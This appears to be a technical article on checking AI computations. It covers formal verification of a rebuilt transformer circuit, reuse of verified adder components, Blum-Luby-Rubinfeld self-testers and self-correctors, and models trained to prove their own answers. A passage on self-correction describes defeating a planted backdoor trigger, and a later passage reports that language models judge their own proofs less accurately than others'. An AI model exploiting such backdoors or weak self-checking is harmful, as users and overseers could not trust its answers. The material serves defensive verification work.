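Somani then built a quotation circuit that a solver could handle, replacing two attention heads with short programs that choose which tokens to read by their identity and position. Because that choice is fixed for any given prompt, the circuit no longer multiplies varying numbers together. When Somani retrained the whole model, it learned to give the right answers without using the programs, so Somani instead adjusted only the weights that read the programs' results. One program turned out to be unnecessary, and the final circuit had three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the remaining program, and from the program to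 the scores.

The verifier confirmed all four properties on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. An earlier encoding needed about 494 seconds to build the formula for one prompt, so the full list would have taken a week. The new version evaluates each prompt in exact fractions until only a comparison of two scores remains.

Robustness can also be checked with simple arithmetic. Suppose the correct quotation mark scores 3 higher than the wrong one, and the weights that turn the last vector into the two scores differ by a total of 150. Shifting each number in the vector by up to ε can reduce the lead by at most 150ε, so the answer stays correct for any ε below 0.02. In the real circuit, the smallest limit over all prompts was 0.015, above the required 0.01.

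### What the proof covers

Somani states that the proof applies only to a rebuilt circuit on a declared list of prompts. It doesn't show that the original model worked this way. The solver had found a wrong answer on a short artificial input outside the list.

The proof covers only the circuit, which is what remains of the rebuilt model after setting every other connection to zero. The complete rebuilt model also answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, but Somani established that by running it. With both programs disabled, it still got 1,256 prompts right, so it has other ways to reach the answer.

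For equivalence, the procedure is exhaustive testing in exact arithmetic, as Somani says, and the measured solver search time was zero. It therefore still has to check every input. Checking 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds. At that rate, 10 billion sums would take about 16 years on the same machine, compared with ten hours for an ordinary test of the small addition model on a fast processor. To do better, a solver would have to cover many sums with one formula, as it did for the carry network.

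The experiment is more useful as evidence about how to design models. Removing normalisation reduced accuracy only slightly, and replacing attention with a fixed rule made exact calculation practical. A developer who knows in advance that a model must be verified could make both choices before training. But the fixed rule was possible because someone could write down which tokens matter. A developer who can do that for a whole task may be close to having an ordinary program that does the task.

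### Putting a verified adder into a larger model

If verification takes a lot of work, it would help to verify a component once and reuse it in many models. Quirke and colleagues tried this with their addition models. They copied the weights of an accurate two-layer adder with three attention heads per layer into a new model with three layers and four heads, then trained the new model mostly on subtraction.

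Most of the 14 models that started from an adder quickly became accurate at both operations, although models trained from scratch could also reach high accuracy. However, training changed what the copied parts did, so the method did not preserve the verified component.

In one model, the researchers traced 48 inserted nodes. Addition used 42 of them, subtraction with a positive answer used 40, and subtraction with a negative answer used 29, so the average node had more than two roles. A node that had supplied only the last digit of a sum typically now supplied three results. For the digits 7 and 4, these are 1 (the last digit of 7 + 4), 3 (7 − 4), and 7 (the last digit of 4 − 7 after borrowing). Nodes that had handled carries also began to handle borrows.

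Quirke and colleagues tried to prevent this by copying the original weights back every 100 training steps, either for the attention heads alone or for the MLPs as well. Both versions had lower accuracy. The larger model apparently needed to adapt the adder to learn subtraction.

The evidence for the original adder doesn't apply to the adapted one, because their weights differ. The adapted adder can be much less reliable. The 11-digit model described earlier, which got more than 1% of additions wrong, had started from a copied adder.

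Keeping the weights identical wouldn't be enough either, because all the components of a transformer read from and add to the same internal vectors. A new attention head can change the values that reach the adder, which may then receive inputs that no valid sum produced in the original model. Another component can alter the adder's result before it becomes an output token. Checksums showed that Somani's frozen weights hadn't changed, but the behaviour of the combined circuit still needed its own proof.

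To reuse the old proof, a developer would have to show that the larger model gives the adder only inputs the proof covers, and that the adder's result reaches the answer unchanged. Until someone proves both, the larger model's additions need a new test, including on the long cascades that the original adder had already passed.

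## Checking each answer instead of the model

A developer can also leave the model unverified and check every answer before using it. The developer then has to show that the checker, which can be a short program that a person wrote, rejects every wrong answer. Retraining the model or moving it to another GPU may change how many answers pass, but it can't make the checker accept a wrong one.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

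This approach is most useful when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Factoring 8,051 into 83 × 97 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms the result. A timetable for a large school is hard to construct, but a simple program can check it for clashes.

If a model reports that no timetable avoids every clash, there is no timetable to check, so the model has to supply a proof. Some proofs take several rounds of questions and answers. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that two networks differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and sends it to the model, which must identify the original. A sufficiently capable model can always do this if the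 networks differ. If they don't, the shuffled copy contains no clue, so the model has to guess, and its chance of being right 23 times in a row is about one in 8 million.

Checking each answer works poorly for addition, because checking a sum takes another addition or a subtraction, and a program that can do either can find the sum without the model. It works even worse for summarising a contract, because no known program can fully check a summary.

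### Program checkers

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) introduced the program checker. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) defines it as follows. A checker receives a program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must pass it with probability at least 2/3. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must fail it with probability at least 2/3. The checker may give either verdict if the program is right on the given input but wrong on some other. Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict can make the chance of a wrong verdict as small as the user wants.

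Warmbrand (2003) points out in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that comparing the program with a second program for the same task is risky, because both may contain the same mistake. The theory therefore requires the checking code to run faster than any correct program for the task, not counting the time the checked program takes, so the checking code can't be doing the task itself.

### Testing addition without knowing the answers

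Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld extended this idea in 1993. Their self-tester estimates how often a program is wrong, and their self-corrector uses a mostly correct program to get correct answers even on inputs where the program fails.

Both are easy to work through for addition modulo M, in which the numbers run from 0 to M − 1 and the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by M. For M = 100,000, this means adding five-digit numbers and dropping the sixth digit of the answer. Let x = (a, b) be a question and P(x) the model's answer. We can add two questions number by number, and a model that adds correctly always satisfies

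P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y) (modulo M)

With M = 100, for example, x = (31, 52) and y = (84, 27) give x + y = (15, 79). The right answers are 83, 11 and 94, and 83 + 11 = 94. The tester draws x and y at random, runs the model on all three questions, and checks only whether the first two answers add up to the third, modulo M.

Suppose the model is wrong on a share ε of all questions. Each of x, y and x + y is uniformly random, and any two of them are independent. If the model gets exactly one of the three wrong, the equation must fail, and the probability of that is at least

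3ε − 6ε²

M doesn't appear in this formula, so the number of tests needn't grow with the size of the numbers. If a million tests all pass, then by the rule of three the chance of failing a test is at most 3.0 per million, with 95% confidence. For small ε, that chance is about 3ε or more, so ε is at most about 1.0 per million. The tests take three million queries, and grading three million random answers with a reference program would give the same limit on ε.

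The formula can't rule out a model that is wrong at least half the time, because it gives zero at ε = ½ and a negative number above that. For example, a model that subtracts instead of adding would pass the first test every time. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore add a second test, which raises one of the numbers by 1 and checks that the answer also rises by 1. Subtraction fails this test when the second number is raised. For addition, checking 20 random answers by hand would also work, since a model that is wrong half the time gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts.

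Devadas and Rubinfeld prove a similar result for ordinary integers. About 800 tests give at least a 3/4 chance of catching any program that is wrong on an eighth or more of its inputs. Devadas and Rubinfeld also turn the self-tester into a checker for a single input. Once the program has passed the self-tester, the checker splits the input into two random parts and compares the program's answer for the whole with the sum of its answers for the parts.

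### Getting right answers from a faulty model

The self-corrector never gives the model the user's actual question. To find a + b, it draws r and s at random from 0 to M − 1 and calculates

P(a + r, b + s) − P(r, s) (modulo M)

If both answers are right, r and s cancel out and leave a + b. For 55555+44445, suppose r is 20713 and s is 61872. The model then adds 76268 to 06317, and 20713 to 61872. Both answers are 82585, so the difference is 0, which matches the last five digits of 100000. In the original question, a carry cascades through every column, but neither of the new questions has a column that sums to 9.

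For any a and b, (a + r, b + s) and (r, s) are each equally likely to be any of the M² possible questions. Each answer is therefore wrong with probability ε, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε.

The two-column rule described earlier is wrong on 1.35% of random five-digit sums. Without the sixth digit, that falls to 0.90%, because one of the three places where the error can start affects only the leading digit. The self-corrected answer is then wrong at most 1.8% of the time on any question. That includes the budget-checking accountant's sums, nearly all of which the rule gets wrong when asked directly. (The missing leading digit is 1 exactly when the five-digit result is smaller than a, so a simple comparison restores it.)

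Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the risk further:

| Repetitions | Model runs | Highest chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.006% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.0000015% |

Self-correction also removes the difference between test questions and real ones. If the model has answered a million random sums without an error, self-correction lowers the accountant's limit on the failure rate from 30% to 6.0 per million, and the same limit holds for every other user. Even someone who knows about a planted backdoor can't choose a question to trigger it, because the model receives only random questions. These guarantees hold only if r and s are truly unpredictable and the model keeps no memory between queries.

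### What the surrounding program must compute

The surrounding program has to do two additions and a subtraction to get one addition from the model. A program that can calculate a + r can also calculate a + b, so self-correction has no practical use for addition.

It makes more sense for multiplication. In the method that Warmbrand describes, the program splits each factor into two random parts, x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, and uses the identity

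x × y = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂ (modulo M)

The model does the four multiplications, and the surrounding program only adds and subtracts. By the school method, multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000 products of digits, while adding them takes about 100 steps. If the model is wrong on at most 1 in 16 random products, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time. Taking a majority vote over several random trials then makes a wrong final answer less likely.

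In *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), Erata, Paradise and colleagues study which functions allow this. There must be a formula that computes the function's value at any input from its values at other inputs, each of them uniformly random. Every polynomial of degree d has such a formula in arithmetic modulo a large enough prime. The formula uses d + 1 random inputs, so the chance of error is at most d + 1 times the failure rate. Experts used to find these formulas by hand. Erata and colleagues' software found them for 43 of 80 mathematical functions, and for 64 when language model agents could suggest new kinds of input to try.

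Some of these formulas are less useful for correction than they look. The formula for the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function common in neural networks, takes real numbers as inputs. There is no uniform distribution over the real numbers, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the random inputs avoid the program's errors. Language tasks are much further from allowing this kind of correction. For example, there is no known way to turn a contract into two random contracts whose summaries combine into a summary of the original.

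### Training a model to prove its answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to supply a proof with each answer. A fixed program, the verifier, accepts or rejects the answer, sometimes after several rounds of questions. The verifier must be complete, meaning that every right answer has a proof it will accept. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can get a wrong answer accepted with more than a small probability s.

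Soundness holds for every input, but a model's verifiability is an average over inputs. It is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to an input drawn from a stated distribution. A model with verifiability β has an accuracy of at least β − s on that distribution.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, it is 53. The proof consists of two whole numbers called Bézout coefficients, which here are 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that

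1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left side, so no common divisor is larger than 53. A smaller common divisor, such as 1, fails because every combination of this form is a multiple of 53. An answer of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212.

Amit and colleagues trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

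| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None given |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generated its own proofs, and training reinforced only those that the verifier accepted. This took over a month on one GPU. The paper gives verifiability before this stage as 40% in one place and 48% in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Adding intermediate steps from Euclid's standard method was more effective, and those runs took about 75 minutes each.

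The model that shows its working is slightly less accurate than the one trained on answers alone, but easier to rely on. The verifier accepts 96.0% of its answers, and users can be certain that those are right. The verifier rejects the other 4.0%, made up of wrong answers (1.4% of the total) and right answers with faulty proofs (2.6%). Users of the answers-only model get about two wrong answers in 1,000 and can't tell which they are. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be wrong on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others.

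Developers now widely use automatic verifiers to train large models. This training doesn't guarantee that a new answer is correct unless the verifier also checks that answer when the model is in use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that self-proving models include this check, whereas most related work uses a verifier only during training.

### Proofs that general-purpose models write

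General-purpose models can now write proofs for existing verifiers, including Lean. Shu and colleagues tested ten models on 100 proof tasks, 24 of which used Lean, Dafny or DRAT. Dafny checks that a program meets its specification, and DRAT is a format for proving that a logical formula has no solution.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol completed 62 of the 100 tasks on average, including 16 of the 24. All the tasks were feasible, because Shu and colleagues kept only those that Sol could finish within ten minutes when given a reference solution. Sol had found the right method in about half of its failures on the 40 tasks with several rounds of questions. Some of the failures came from breaking the message format or misusing tools. Such a failure is inconvenient for the user but safe, because the verifier rejects the attempt.

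This protection is much weaker when another language model checks the answers. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), o3 correctly judged 92% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's proofs but only 81% of its own. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

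### Wrong specifications and rejected answers

A checker can only enforce the specification it has. Taken literally, the rule that Amit and colleagues state for the greatest common divisor would accept −53 for 212 and 159, with coefficients −1 and 1, so the verifier also has to require a positive answer. Similarly, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether the statement matches what the user meant.

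*Sable* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that an output came from running a particular model exactly as specified. Such a proof could settle which system produced an answer, which is difficult when the same weights behave differently on different machines. It doesn't establish that the answer is correct, so if the model adds wrongly, the proof will still be valid for the wrong sum.

When a checker rejects an answer, Amit and colleagues suggest running the model again or finding a better one. Running it again helps only if the model can produce a different answer, so a system that always picks the most probable token needs a fallback, such as a slower program or a person. Rejections, like errors, can also cluster. If a model has 96% verifiability on random inputs, a user whose questions all come from the other 4% could have nearly every answer rejected.
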